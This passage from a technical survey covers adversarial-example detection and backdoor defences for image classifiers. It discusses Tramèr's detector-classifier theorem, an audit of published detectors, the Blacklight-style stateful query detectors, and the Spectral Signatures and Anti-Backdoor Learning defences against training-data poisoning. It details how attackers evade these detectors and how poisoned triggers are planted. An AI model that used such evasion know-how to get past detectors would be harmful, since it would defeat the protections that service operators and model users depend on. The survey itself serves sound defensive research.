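Suppose C is robust on an image x whose true class is y. Then C gives the class y to everything within ε/2 of x, so D accepts x and labels it correctly. Now suppose an attacker moves x to some z at most ε away, and D accepts z as class c. Then C gives the class c to everything within ε/2 of z. The midpoint between x and z is within ε/2 of both, so C gives it both y and c, which must be the same class. D can therefore fail only on images where C is not robust, so D's robust risk with detection at ε is at most β.

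Tramèr states this result for any distance, but the proof works only if the midpoint exists. It exists for the L2 and L∞ distances, but not always for L0, which counts altered pixels. No image is halfway between two that differ in a single pixel.

The new detector also rejects every clean image within ε/2 of a class boundary. If C has a robust accuracy of 79%, D rejects or misclassifies 21% of clean images.

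Together, the two results show how much robustness a model can gain from the option to reject inputs. The best CIFAR-10 classifier in Tramèr's comparison had a robust accuracy of 85% at an L∞ budget of 2/255 and 79% at 4/255. The converse turns this classifier into a slow detector with 85% robust accuracy at 4/255, six points higher than the classifier's own accuracy at that budget. If no classifier, however slow, could beat 85% at 2/255, then no detector could beat 85% at 4/255.

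### What the theorem leaves open

The classifier built from a detector is far too slow to use. It has to search the region around z for an input that D accepts. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 pixel values, and when D is a neural network, there is no known efficient search that is sure to find such an input. A good detector would therefore imply only a good but impractical classifier. How surprising such a classifier would be depends on whether unlimited computing time makes robust classification easier.

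Tramèr suspects that it does not. The slow classifier needs no training data beyond what D used, and data seems to be scarcer than computing power. Schmidt and colleagues proved in 2018, for an artificial task, that robust classifiers need more data than ordinary ones, however much computing power is available. On CIFAR-10, training on adversarial examples can reach 100% robust accuracy on the training images, so the difficulty is generalizing to new images. The slow classifier also does its extra computing after training, which is presumably less useful than unlimited computing during training. All of this is evidence about known methods, and someone may still find a way to use extra computing time to improve robustness.

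Proven limits on classifiers carry over to detectors if they hold however much computing time the classifier uses. For example, Tsipras and colleagues showed that, on certain tasks, every classifier with high accuracy on clean inputs has a high robust risk at some budget ε. A detector with the same clean accuracy must then have at least that risk at 2ε. (Tramèr writes ε/2 here, apparently by mistake.) Limits that hold only when computing time is bounded do not carry over. Cryptographers can construct artificial tasks on which learning a robust classifier is computationally infeasible, but a fast detector for such a task would not contradict that result.

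The proof also requires a true distance, so it does not cover adversarial patches. A patch attacker can change the pixels in one contiguous block by any amount, and only the size of the block is limited. If a small patch in the top left corner turns x into z, and another in the bottom right turns z into w, no single small patch turns x into w. The triangle inequality therefore fails, and the search in step 2 could end at an input where D's guarantee does not apply.

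The theorem also gives no reason to doubt a detector built for one specific attack. Robust risk covers every change within the budget, but a detector of FGSM examples only has to catch what FGSM produces. It can catch almost all of those examples and still have a robust risk close to 1.

### An audit of fourteen detectors

Tramèr also used the theorem to check published results. A detector with 90% robust accuracy at 8/255 implies that a slow classifier with 90% robust accuracy at 4/255 exists. No CIFAR-10 classifier trained on the standard data had exceeded about 79% at 4/255, so reporting such a detector amounts to reporting a breakthrough in robust classification.

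Few papers on detection give a robust accuracy, but it follows approximately from figures that many of them do give:

robust accuracy with detection ≥ 1 − (FPR + FNR + clean error),

where FPR is the false positive rate, FNR is the share of attacks that the detector misses, and the clean error is the classifier's error rate on clean images. The sum may count one image twice, so the published results may imply even more than the bound. Papers that report only an AUC do not allow the calculation. For a CIFAR-10 detector that Raghuram and colleagues published in 2021, the three rates were 20%, 19% and 5%, which leaves 56% at an L2 budget of 4.0. The best classifier known to Tramèr reached 10% at 2.0.

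The table shows ten of the sixteen comparisons, in per cent. There are sixteen because Tramèr checked fourteen detectors, two of them on two datasets each.

| Detector | Dataset | Budget ε | Detector at ε (at least) | Best classifier at ε/2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extra class (Grosse and colleagues) | MNIST | L∞ 0.5 | 98 | 94 |
| Local intrinsic dimensionality | MNIST | L2 4.2 | 99 | 72 |
| One detector per class (Yin and colleagues) | CIFAR-10 | L2 1.7 | 90 | 66 |
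| Kernel density | CIFAR-10 | L2 2.7 | 43 | 36 |
| Miller and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | L2 2.9 | 75 | 30 |
| Mahalanobis distance | CIFAR-10 | L∞ 20/255 | 81 | 59 |
| NIC | CIFAR-10 | L∞ 4/255 | 96 | 85 |
| NIC | ImageNet | L∞ 2/255 | 68 | 55 |
| Feature squeezing | ImageNet | L2 1.0 | 67 | 54 |
| Hendrycks and Gimpel | ImageNet | L∞ 10/255 | 76 | 30 |

The fifth row is a detector from 2019 with a reported robust accuracy of 75% at an L2 budget of 2.9. If that figure were right, the classifier built from it would be 75% accurate at a budget of 1.45, more than double the 30% that the best real classifier reached. None of the fourteen papers claimed such an advance in robust classification. More likely, the attacks in the tests were too weak, since most of these detectors had been tested only against attacks that weren't designed to evade them.

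Twelve of the fourteen detectors beat the best classifier. Tramèr describes all twelve as far ahead, which overstates the results for kernel density, which led by seven points, and for an ImageNet detector, which scored 7% against 5%. The other two scored below the classifiers, at 66% against 79% and 30% against 55%. Their lower scores don't show that these two detectors worked, because a mistaken figure also passes the check if it is low enough. A slow detector built from the same classifiers would have outperformed both.

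Raghuram and colleagues also tested their detector on MNIST at an L2 budget of 8.9, which exceeds the average distance from a digit to the nearest example of a different digit. An attacker with this budget can often replace a 3 with a genuine 8, which no detector could handle. Because the reported results still come to 74%, the attack must have missed many inputs that would have evaded the detector.

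The classifier figures date from 2021 and 2022, and any progress since then narrows the gaps. The small gaps could easily have closed. To close the gap in the 75% case, robust accuracy at 1.45 would need to have risen from 30% to 75%. The new classifier would also have to learn from the same images as the detector, because the slow classifier uses no others. Tramèr therefore compared the CIFAR-10 detectors with a classifier trained without outside data. Anyone who checks a new detector should compare it with the best current classifier under the same restriction.

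Even with the old figures, the check is useful for newer detectors. Lapid and colleagues reported that, at a budget of 16/255 and a false positive rate of 5%, at most 2% of informed attacks on average got past RADAR. If the protected classifier had a clean error of 10%, its robust accuracy with detection would be 83%, which would imply a classifier with 83% robust accuracy at 8/255. The best classifier in the audit had 79% at 4/255, which is one more reason to have RADAR tested independently. The robust accuracy of the November 2026 verifier, about 40% at 8/255, is not suspicious in this way, because a slow detector made from the 79% classifier would have almost twice that.

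### Certified detection

With a certified defence, the defender tries to prove for each image that no change within the budget can produce a wrong answer. The certified accuracy is the share of images for which the proof succeeds. These figures are low, but stronger attacks developed later cannot reduce them.

Certified defenses also fit the theorem closely. In 2020, Zhang and colleagues certified a CIFAR-10 classifier at 39% robust accuracy for an L∞ budget of 4/255, which implies a slow detector with 39% at 8/255. In 2021, Sheikholeslami and colleagues built a fast certified detector that reached 37% at 8/255. When the budgets were doubled, the classifier reached 33% at 8/255 and the detector 32% at 16/255.

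Tramèr takes the match as evidence that, with current techniques, rejection doubles the budget a defence can handle and does little else. Two pairs of figures are weak evidence, though, and the argument about computing time is weaker here because a defender with unlimited time could certify any robust classifier by checking every point within the budget. It would therefore not have been very surprising if a certified detector had done much better than the certified classifiers.

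Certification also makes the converse construction practical. The detector tries to certify the classifier's answer within ε/2 of z, instead of searching around z for a different class, and rejects z if certification fails. Certification sometimes fails on safe inputs, so this detector rejects more clean images than the ideal one would.

### KoALA

Two recent detectors come with proofs that an attack must reveal itself under certain conditions. Li and Shoukry (2025), in *KoALA*, take the activations that a network computes just before its final layer and rescale them to be positive and add up to 1. They compare this vector p with a prototype c for each class, which for an ordinary classifier is the average vector of its training images. The comparison uses two measures:

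- The KL divergence, Σ cᵢ log(cᵢ / pᵢ), which picks up many small shifts.
- A count of the features for which |cᵢ − pᵢ| is more than τ times the average difference, which picks up a few large ones.

The detector finds the class with the closest prototype under each measure. If both measures give the same class, the detector outputs it, and otherwise it rejects the image. Li and Shoukry fine-tune the network so that both measures work on clean images, and use no attack examples.

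Their theorem shows that a change to the features of total size at most ε cannot lead both measures to the same wrong class. It assumes that no feature changes by more than 3/16 of its value, that both measures classify the clean image correctly, and that the right and wrong prototypes differ enough in at least one feature. To mislead the KL divergence, the attacker has to push the features far enough in one particular direction. Misleading the count requires moving some features by a minimum amount, which leaves too little of ε for that push.

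The required difference between the prototypes depends on the features of the clean image. The defender does not have that image when an altered one arrives, so the theorem cannot provide a guarantee for any particular input at inference time. In the proof, τ is also chosen for each case, whereas the detector in the CIFAR-10 experiments used 0.75 throughout.

One step of the proof needs fixing. Li and Shoukry replace log(1 + t), where t is the relative change in a feature, with t, and treat this as an overestimate of the attacker's progress. It is an underestimate for any feature where the wrong prototype has the smaller value, and there must be such a feature because both prototypes add up to 1. For example, if the wrong prototype is smaller by 0.2 and the attacker lowers the feature by 15%, the real progress is 0.0325 and the estimate is 0.03. The limit of 3/16 keeps such errors small,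 so a slightly stricter condition would probably fix the proof.

On CIFAR-10, with PGD at 2/255, 3,345 of 5,000 test images met the theorem's conditions. KoALA rejected or correctly classified the attacked version of every one. It did so for 42% of the other 1,655 images. With CLIP on Tiny-ImageNet, which has many more classes, only 510 of 5,000 images met the conditions.

These results are compatible with Tramèr's theorem. Over all 5,000 CIFAR-10 images, the published counts give a robust accuracy with detection of at least 72% against PGD at 4/255. By the theorem, this implies a classifier with 72% robust accuracy at 2/255, which is below the 85% achieved by the best classifier in the audit. The guarantee covers small changes to features, which are much easier to withstand than small changes to pixels. Adversarial examples work because a small change to the pixels can become a large change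 to the features. To turn the guarantee into one about pixels, a defender would also need to bound how much the network amplifies changes, and for a typical network the resulting guarantee would probably cover only very small pixel changes.

### Rounding pixels to primes

Kaul, Babar and colleagues (2026), in *Provable Adversarial Detection*, also look for disagreement between two views of an image. The first is the network's features. To create the second, they multiply each pixel value by 10ᵏ, drop the fraction, and move to the next prime below or above, depending on a secret bit for that pixel. With k = 2, a value of 0.38 becomes 38, then 37 or 41, and dividing by 100 gives 0.37 or 0.41. Primes are irregularly spaced, so an attacker without the bits cannot easily predict the result.

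In each view, the detector finds the clean images closest to the incoming one. It then compares the two groups of neighbours using the Gromov–Wasserstein distance, which uses only the distances within each group and so needs no common coordinates. A support vector machine decides from six measures of mismatch. It ordinarily learns from labelled clean and adversarial examples, so the detector appears to need attack access.

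Kaul and colleagues prove that a pixel's rounded value stays the same under any change smaller than the distance to the nearest prime. For k = 4, that distance is at most 0.0018, less than half the smallest commonly used perturbation budget, 1/255. Ordinary attacks will therefore change the rounded image too.

Their main theorem gives a margin between the Gromov–Wasserstein distances of clean and attacked images, which holds with high probability. If the margin is positive and the detector estimates the distance to within a third of it, a suitable threshold makes no errors. But the margin can be zero, and the bounds make a positive one demanding. For a clean image with K neighbours, the squared distance is at most

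4(1 − 1/K) U²,

where U adds up the largest neighbour distances expected in the two views. For an attacked image, it is at least

2θ(1 − θ)(γ − W)², provided that γ > W.

Here γ is the gap, among the features, between the attacked image's nearer and farther neighbours, θ is the share of farther ones, and W is the width of the neighbourhood in the prime view. With K = 8, as in the experiments, and θ = ½, the second bound exceeds the first only if γ is greater than W + 2.65U. (A margin can also arise the other way round, if clean images have the larger distance.)

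The bound on W assumes that the attack leaves the neighbours in the prime view unchanged. If the neighbours among the features also stay the same, the attack doesn't change the distance, which depends only on the neighbours. The guarantee therefore covers attacks that rearrange the neighbours among the features but not those in the prime view.

Kaul and colleagues argue that the margin grows with the square of the budget. Their assumption sets an upper limit on how far an attack moves the features on average, but growth would require a lower limit. When they calculate γ from clean data and the budget, the guaranteed gap shrinks as the budget increases. An informed attacker would look for a change that fools the classifier while disturbing the neighbours as little as possible, and an assumption about averages does not rule out such a change.

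On CIFAR-10, the detector was more than 95% accurate on 12 of 13 attacks. It was 85.7% accurate on the other, blurring, which distorts both views in similar ways. If half the test images were adversarial, the published rates for PGD imply a robust accuracy with detection of roughly 90%. Kaul and colleagues ran PGD at budgets of 4/255 and 8/255. At either budget, 90% is more than Tramèr's check allows, since the best classifiers in the audit had robust accuracies of 85% and 79% at half those budgets. But these attacks were not designed to evade the detector. Against attackers who knew everything except the secret bits, accuracy fell to between 84% and 90% on three datasets.

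The secret bits affect what such a result can show. Once the defender has chosen them, the detector is a fixed rule, and its robust risk includes every harmful input within the budget, even those that only someone who knows the bits could find. Secrecy can make failures hard to find without making them rare, so the detector may do better in tests than the theorem would suggest, as long as the bits stay secret. In the tests by Kaul and colleagues, the informed attackers averaged over many possible sets of bits and did not try to work out the real ones by querying the detector.

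## Detecting an attack from a series of queries

An attacker who cannot read a model's weights can still find an adversarial example by sending the model many slightly different inputs and studying the outputs. A stateful detector looks for such a series by recording past inputs and measuring how closely each new one resembles them, whereas single-input scores measure how unusual an image is.

The attacker needs a series of queries because each answer reveals little. To estimate a gradient, for example, the attacker adds small random changes to an image and checks which raise the score of the wrong class. This gives the direction for one step, and each further step needs another round of queries. Li, Shan and colleagues (2022) report in *Blacklight* that HopSkipJump, an attack that needs only the predicted labels, took an average of 1,205 queries on CIFAR-10 and 12,402 on ImageNet. In the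 attacks they studied, consecutive queries were 20 to 380 times closer together than two ordinary images.

*Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks* (Chen, Carlini and Wagner, 2019) introduced the first detector of this kind. For each account, it stored a summary of every image submitted, computed by a network trained to give similar pictures similar summaries. If a new image's summary was too close on average to the 50 nearest stored summaries, the service closed the account. A standard attack set off 288 detections before it succeeded, so the attacker would have needed about 288 accounts. The best evasive attack that Chen and colleagues found still set off 97. The detector deters attackers only if accounts are expensive. When Li and colleagues let attackers open a new account after each ban, the attacks succeeded as often as they did with no defence.

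### How Blacklight works

Blacklight compares each input with those from every account, so switching accounts does not help. It works as follows:

1. Add a secret random number to each pixel value and round the result to steps of 50. Most small changes disappear.
2. Lay the values out in a row and take every run of 20 neighbours, called a window. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values and therefore 3,053 windows.
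3. Apply a hash function to each window. This turns the window into a number that looks random. Identical windows always give the same number, but working back from the number to the window is impractical.
4. Keep the 50 largest numbers as the image's fingerprint, and store it.
5. Reject the image if its fingerprint shares more than 25 numbers with any stored one. Otherwise, pass the original image to the classifier.

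A toy version shows how fingerprints overlap. Take images of eight pixels, leave out the secret numbers, use windows of three pixels, and keep the four largest hashes. (The hashes here are invented.)

| | First query | Second query |
|---|---|---|
| Pixel values | 48, 60, 118, 203, 171, 90, 35, 140 | 51, 57, 121, 206, 168, 93, 32, 143 |
| Rounded down to steps of 50 | 0, 1, 2, 4, 3, 1, 0, 2 | 1, 1, 2, 4, 3, 1, 0, 2 |
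| Hashes of the six windows | 57, 91, 18, 76, 83, 32 | 64, 91, 18, 76, 83, 32 |
| Fingerprint | 91, 83, 76, 57 | 91, 83, 76, 64 |

Every pixel has changed by 3, but only the first has crossed a rounding boundary. That pixel belongs to only one window, so the fingerprints still share three of their four numbers. If a match requires more than half the numbers to be the same, the detector rejects the second query.

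In an earlier version of the paper, Li, Shan and colleagues (2020) bounded the probability of a match. Suppose that two images have N hashes each, of which D differ, and that a match requires more than T shared numbers in fingerprints of length S. The probability is at most

Σ C(N − D, k) · C(D, S − k) / C(N, S), summing over k = T + 1, …, S,

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. With Blacklight's settings for CIFAR-10, two images that share 30% of their hashes match less than once in 1,000 times. However, a store of a million fingerprints gives each new image a million chances to match, so unrelated images must share far less than 30%. They apparently do, since Blacklight wrongly rejected only 0.37% of a million ImageNet pictures.

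Li and colleagues tested Blacklight against eight attacks on four image datasets. It rejected at least 96.8% of the queries from seven of the attacks. The eighth, the Boundary attack, moves more slowly towards its target image, and Blacklight rejected about 64% of its queries on three datasets and 95% on ImageNet. No attack produced an adversarial example within 100,000 queries. A version of Blacklight for text rejected at least 99.7% of the queries from three attacks on a classifier of film reviews, with a false positive rate of 0.49%.

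### The attacker must not have the weights

Many detectors of single images need attack access, model access or both, and a strict test assumes that the attacker has the classifier's weights. Blacklight needs neither kind of access, because it runs outside the classifier and clean images are enough to set its threshold. But it protects the classifier only if the attacker lacks the weights, because an attacker who has them can do the whole search on a private computer and send only the finished image.

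According to *AdvQDet* (2024), a paper on a later stateful detector, users can access most commercial models only through an interface, so the assumption is often reasonable. It fails for any model whose weights are public or stolen.

An attacker without the weights can still prepare one adversarial example on a substitute model and send it once, which leaves no series of queries to detect. Chen et al. and Li et al. both acknowledge this gap and suggest closing it by training the classifier on adversarial examples made with several other models. When Chen et al. did this, the success rate of FGSM examples from a substitute fell from 74% to 14%, but the error rate on clean images rose from 7.8% to 14.6%. An attacker who would accept any error needs no adversarial example, because a classifier with 92% accuracy gets about one ordinary image in 13 wrong.

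Attackers can also adapt their queries to the detector. Feng, Fawaz and colleagues (2023) did this in *Stateful Defenses for Machine Learning Models Are Not Yet Secure*, raising attack success rates against recent stateful detectors, including Blacklight, from almost 0% to almost 100%.

### Users who send similar images

Honest users also send similar pictures. Li and colleagues downloaded 80,000 Flickr photographs for each of 20 search terms, such as "teapot" and "snail", and Blacklight wrongly rejected an average of 0.37%. It wrongly rejected 1.74% of frames from videos of celebrities' faces.

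They had first removed images that were pixel-for-pixel copies of others, which made up 5.7% of the video frames. Blacklight would have rejected those copies, and on a real service many people may send the same popular picture. The service could avoid this problem by repeating its earlier answer when it receives an exact copy, since an attacker learns nothing new from a repeated answer.

A stricter definition of similarity causes fewer false alarms but also misses more attacks. Hooda, Mangaokar and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks*, proved a limit on detectors that measure the distance between two images' features. Let δ be the random change that an attacker adds to an image, and M the average distance between two ordinary images. Let K and k be the most and the least by which computing the features can stretch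 a distance. Then

detection rate ≤ Pr[ ‖δ‖ ≤ (K / k) · M / (1 − FPR) ],

where FPR is the probability that two ordinary images match. Because K is at least as large as k, the limit stays close to 100% unless the attacker's changes are about as large as the distance between two unrelated pictures. The theorem therefore leaves room for a nearly perfect detector of ordinary query attacks. The experiments say more about practice. For both Blacklight and PIHA, another detector based on hashes, Hooda and colleagues found that more widely spaced attack queries made the trade-off worse.

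### Adding the model's scores

A fixed camera is a harder case than a face video because its background hardly changes. Lee, Fang and Chang proposed using the classifier's scores to tell an attack from a harmless series in *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* (June 2026). An attacker chooses each query based on earlier answers, so the scores tend to drift during the attack. Lee and colleagues expected the scores for similar but harmless images to vary without a trend.

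Their framework has two phases. The first resembles Blacklight, but it rounds pixel values to coarser steps of 80, with some randomness in the rounding, and compares a random sample of windows. It collects similar inputs into groups. Once a group has 15 members, the second phase takes the class that the classifier gave to the first member and lists the scores of all the members for that class. It then applies the Ljung–Box test, a standard check for correlation over time:

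Q = n(n + 2) Σ ρⱼ² / (n − j), summing over j = 1, …, h.

Here n is the number of scores, ρⱼ is the correlation between scores j places apart, and h is the largest gap considered. If 15 scores fall in a straight line, ρ₁ is 0.8, and with h = 1 the statistic is 11.7. Independent scores would produce a value that high about 0.06% of the time. The framework flags any group for which this probability is below 2.5%. If ρ₁ were 0.2, the statistic would be 0.73 and the probability 39%, so the framework would not flag the group.

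The defender needs the classifier's scores but not its weights or activations. Lee and colleagues also used examples from one attack to set the thresholds, so their version required some access to an attack. They then tested 100 series of each type, with 50 queries per series. The table shows how many series each detector flagged, first for CIFAR-10 and then for ImageNet.

| Type of series | Blacklight, default settings | Blacklight, tuned for accuracy | Two-phase framework |
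|---|---|---|---|
| Five kinds of attack | 100 / 100 | 53 / 41 | 100 / 100 |
| Unrelated images | 0 / 18 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 |
| One image with random noise | 97 / 76 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 |
| Successive camera stills | 100 / 96 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 |

Blacklight's result on camera stills looks far worse than the 1.74% for face videos, partly because false alarms were counted per series for the stills and per frame for the videos. If each frame had an independent 1.74% chance of a false alarm, 58% of series of 50 frames would contain at least one. The framework's perfect record may also be hard to repeat with other cameras. For instance, the scores for a harmless scene could drift as the light fades.

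Lee and colleagues also tested two attacks adapted with the method of Feng and colleagues. They ran these against the first phase alone, on 20 images per dataset, with a limit of 50,000 queries. On CIFAR-10, neither attack succeeded against Blacklight or the new framework. The results for ImageNet were as follows:

| Adapted attack | Success against Blacklight | Average queries when successful | Success against the first phase | Typical queries with no defence |
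|---|---|---|---|---|
| HopSkipJump | 35% | 23,075 | 0% | 20,000–24,000 |
| Boundary | 55% | 41,073 | 0% | 30,000–35,000 |

When HopSkipJump succeeded against Blacklight, it needed about as many queries as it would have without a defence. The new framework did better, with no successful attacks in 20 attempts, but the true success rate could still be as high as about 14%. The attacks may also have been weaker than necessary, because they never succeeded against Blacklight on CIFAR-10, whereas Feng and colleagues had reported success rates of almost 100% against it on several datasets.

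Lee and colleagues argue that the noise needed to evade the first phase would defeat the purpose of the attack. They acknowledge that their results do not rule out an attack succeeding with more than 50,000 queries. The second phase relies on drift in the scores, and they report no test against an attacker who tries to disguise that drift.

### Storage and privacy

Blacklight's fingerprints take up about 2 GB per million inputs. Checking a CIFAR-10 image against a million of them takes 4 to 8 milliseconds, while classifying it takes 50. Li and colleagues cite 300 million images a day for Facebook. At that rate, the fingerprints would take up about 600 GB a day.

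The defender must therefore empty the store from time to time, which lets a patient attacker start over. Li and colleagues estimated that with daily resets, an attacker who stopped at each rejection and resumed the next day would need about three years to produce one adversarial example on CIFAR-10. The two-phase framework used about 25 MB in its tests, partly because it limits the number of groups and discards those that have gone longest without a new query. On a busy service, it might discard a slow attack's group before the group reached 15 queries.

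Chen and colleagues point out that keeping users' images creates a privacy risk. Fingerprints are safer because they do not show the picture, but anyone who has Blacklight's secret numbers can compute the fingerprint of a known picture and check whether somebody has sent it. Even without those numbers, an ordinary user may be able to send a picture and infer from a rejection that somebody else recently sent a near-copy, because Blacklight compares inputs across accounts. Separate records for each account would prevent this leak, but they would also let an attacker spread one series of queries over many accounts.

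## Searching the training data and the training run for tampering

A stateful detector compares each input with earlier ones, so it finds attacks that single-input scores miss. A defender who trains the model can make many more comparisons, because the whole dataset and its labels are available at once. In the simplest backdoor attacks, the poisoned images have the wrong labels. The defender can also record how quickly the model learns each example, and has hours or days to search.

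Wrongly rejecting a training image also does less harm than wrongly rejecting an input at inference, which turns away an honest user. The model loses only what it would have learned from the image, which is very little if thousands of similar images remain. The defender can therefore throw out many clean examples to be fairly sure of removing the poisoned ones, and then retrain.

The best-known filter for training data, Spectral Signatures, needs a complete training run of its own before it can remove anything.

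### Spectral Signatures

Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, considered an attacker who adds images of one class to the training data, marked with a trigger and labelled as another class. The attacker may know the network's architecture and the training algorithm but does not run the training. The defender proceeds as follows:

1. Train a network on the suspect data, backdoor included.
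2. For each class, compute the learned representation R(x) of every training image with that label, and subtract the class average R̄.
3. Find the direction v in which the resulting vectors vary most. This is the top singular vector of the matrix that has the vectors as its rows, or in other words their first principal component.
4. Give each image the score τ(x) = [(R(x) − R̄) · v]², its squared distance from the average along v.
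5. Remove the highest-scoring images, up to 1.5 times the number that the defender thinks may be poisoned.
6. Train a new network from scratch on the remaining images.

Tran and colleagues write ε for the assumed share of poisoned examples. This ε is unrelated to the perturbation budget, which is also written ε in work on adversarial examples.

The method relies on training to amplify the trigger. Suppose an attacker adds one grey pixel to pictures of planes and labels them as birds. The network can fit these images only by treating the pixel as strong evidence for "bird", so the pixel strongly affects the representation. Tran and colleagues also tried their method directly on the images, but the signal was too weak because the trigger is lost in the ordinary variation between pictures. In the representations, adding poisoned planes to the birds raised the top singular value from 1,194 to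 1,613, and adding poisoned cars to the cats raised it from 1,017 to 1,884.

### How far apart the two groups must be

Let the clean representations in a class have mean μ_D and the poisoned ones mean μ_W, and let the variance within each group be at most σ² in every direction. Tran and colleagues show that the top singular vector can separate the groups if

‖μ_D − μ_W‖² ≥ 6σ² / ε.

For ε = 0.05 and σ = 1, the squared distance must be at least 120, so the means must be at least about 11 apart. If only 1% of the class is poisoned, the required distance rises to about 24.5, because a smaller group adds less to the variance.

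The covariance of the whole class shows where the condition comes from. Write Δ for μ_D − μ_W, and Σ_D and Σ_W for the covariances of the two groups. The covariance of the mixture is then

(1 − ε)Σ_D + εΣ_W + ε(1 − ε)ΔΔᵀ.

In the example, the first two terms together add at most 1 to the variance in any direction. The last term adds 0.05 × 0.95 × 120 = 5.7 along the line between the two means and nothing at right angles to it. The direction of greatest variance must therefore lie close to that line.

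Suppose that v lies exactly along the line between the clean and poisoned means. The average of the whole class is then 0.55 from the clean mean and 10.4 from the poisoned one. By Chebyshev's inequality, which holds for any distribution, at most 5% of a group lies more than 4.47 standard deviations from its mean. At most 5% of the clean images are therefore more than 4.47 + 0.55 = 5.02 from the class average. A poisoned image would have to be nearly 5.4 from the poisoned mean to come that close to the class average, and at most 3.4% of poisoned images are that far from it. A cutoff at a distance of about 5, or a score of 25, therefore separates most of the clean images from most of the poisoned ones.

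The condition does not guarantee that removing the top-scoring share ε removes all the poison, although Tran and colleagues conclude that it essentially does. Up to 5% of the clean images may also score above the cutoff, which could be almost as many as there are poisoned images. In the worst case, nearly two-thirds of the images the defender removes would be clean, and 45% of the poison would remain. Far fewer clean images probably score that high in real data, because the bound relies on Chebyshev's inequality, which allows for very irregular distributions. If the clean group were Gaussian, fewer than one clean image in 100,000 would score above the cutoff.

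### What the filter removed on CIFAR-10

CIFAR-10 has 5,000 training images in each class. Tran and colleagues added 250 poisoned images to one class, equal to 5% of its original images, using a single pixel, an X or an L as the trigger. Before any images were removed, the network put most test images with the trigger in the attacker's chosen class. The table gives this success rate before and after the defence. The last column gives the rate for a network trained without poisoned images.

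| Target class | Success before | Poisoned images left, of 250 | Success after retraining | Success on a clean network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bird (first attack) | 74.2% | 57 | 2.0% | 1.2% |
| Cat (first attack) | 83.3% | 24 | 0.2% | 0.1% |
| Frog | 88.8% | 10 | 0.1% | 0.3% |
| Dog | 89.8% | 7 | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Bird (second attack) | 97.9% | 0 | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Cat (second attack) | 98.6% | 0 | 8.3% | 8.0% |
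| Deer | 99.3% | 0 | 1.1% | 1.0% |
| Horse | 99.8% | 0 | 1.0% | 0.8% |

The filter missed the most poisoned images in the attacks where the backdoor worked least well. This fits the explanation above, since a network that has only partly learned a trigger has not amplified it as much. In the worst case, the filter left 57 poisoned images, which were too few to install the backdoor again. When Tran and colleagues doubled the number of poisoned images to 500, at most seven remained after filtering in any of these attacks.

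The filter also discarded many clean images. A defender who assumes there are 250 poisoned images removes 375 from each of the ten classes, because any class might contain the poison, so at least 3,500 of the 3,750 removed images are clean. Rejecting 7% of clean inputs would be a nuisance at inference time, but removing that share of the clean training images made no visible difference to accuracy. The retrained networks classified 92.2% to 93.0% of clean test images correctly, compared with 92.7% for a network trained on clean data.

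Poisoned images might be harder to detect in a class that contains very different kinds of image, because the representations of its clean images vary more. To test this, Tran and colleagues merged cats and dogs into a class of "pets" and added poisoned cars to it. The filter removed every poisoned image. When they put poisoned pets among the cars instead, at most six poisoned images remained after filtering. However, they chose which layer's representations to use partly by how many poisoned images it helped them remove. A real defender couldn't do this without knowing which images were poisoned, although many of the network's later layers also worked.

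Activation Clustering, which Bryant Chen and colleagues proposed in the same year, also looks for two groups in each class's representations. *Revisiting the Assumption of Latent Separability for Backdoor Defenses* (Qi, Xie and colleagues, 2022) describes how such defences generally work. The defender first judges whether a class's representations form one group or two and, if there are two, removes the images in the suspicious one. The defender can keep every image in a class that forms a single group, so this approach may discard less clean data than removing a fixed quota. Both methods depend on what Qi and colleagues call the latent separability assumption, that poisoned and clean images of the target class form separate clusters in the network's representations.

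### Examples that the model learns too quickly

Spectral Signatures examines a network that has already learned the backdoor, while Li, Koren and colleagues (2021), in *Anti-Backdoor Learning*, studied how a network learns it. They poisoned 10% of CIFAR-10 with each of nine attacks and recorded the average loss on clean and poisoned images separately. The loss on poisoned images fell much faster during the first few epochs (passes through the data), and for six of the attacks it was almost zero after two epochs. The network learns the backdoor faster because "this trigger means this class" is a far simpler rule than any that distinguishes cats from dogs.

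It might seem enough to stop after five epochs and discard the images with the lowest loss. Li and colleagues found that this does not work. Some poisoned images still have a high loss at that point, and certain attacks succeed with as few as 50 poisoned images, so the filter can't afford many misses. Waiting longer does not help either, because after about 20 epochs many clean images have a low loss as well. Their method therefore changes the training itself:

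1. For the first 20 epochs, minimise sign(ℓ − γ) · ℓ for each example, where ℓ is its loss and γ = 0.5. Whenever the loss falls below 0.5, the sign flips and training pushes the loss back up.
2. Set aside the 1% of examples with the lowest loss.
3. For the remaining 80 epochs, minimise the average loss on the other 99% *minus* the average loss on the 1% set aside.

A loss of 0.5 means the network gives an image's label a probability of 61%. Step 1 keeps most clean images near that level, while the loss on many poisoned images quickly falls well below it. Without step 1, the isolated 1% contained far more clean images. In step 3, the network learns to get the isolated images wrong, which breaks the link between the trigger and the target class.

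The isolated 1% of CIFAR-10 is 500 images. If 5,000 images are poisoned, the network keeps training on at least 4,500 of them. The method can still work because all the poisoned images train the network to make the same association, so unlearning it from a few hundred is enough. When Li and colleagues instead isolated 20% of the data, discarded it and retrained from scratch, the BadNets attack still succeeded 11.2% of the time, compared with 3.0% for the full method.

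Across ten attacks on CIFAR-10, the method cut the average success rate from 97.7% to 7.7%. It did worst against the Composite attack (29.8%), the Dynamic attack (18.5%), whose trigger varies from image to image, and Blend (16.2%), which mixes a second picture into the whole image. Li and colleagues suspect that blended triggers are hard to isolate because clean pictures can contain similar patterns. Networks trained with the method averaged 84.8% accuracy on clean images, compared with 89.1% for an ordinary network trained on clean data, so Li and colleagues somewhat overstate the result when they describe the two as the same.

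The method tolerated far more poison than Spectral Signatures is designed for. With half the training set poisoned, four attacks succeeded between 5% and 27% of the time. With 70% poisoned, BadNets still succeeded only 5% of the time, but Blend reached 62% and Dynamic 69%.

Li and colleagues also tried Activation Clustering and Spectral Signatures for picking the 1%. Both did well on BadNets and the Trojan attack but poorly on the other four attacks. Li and colleagues attribute the failures to complex triggers that cover the whole image. The original tests of Spectral Signatures used single pixels and small shapes as triggers.

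### Later ways of monitoring the run

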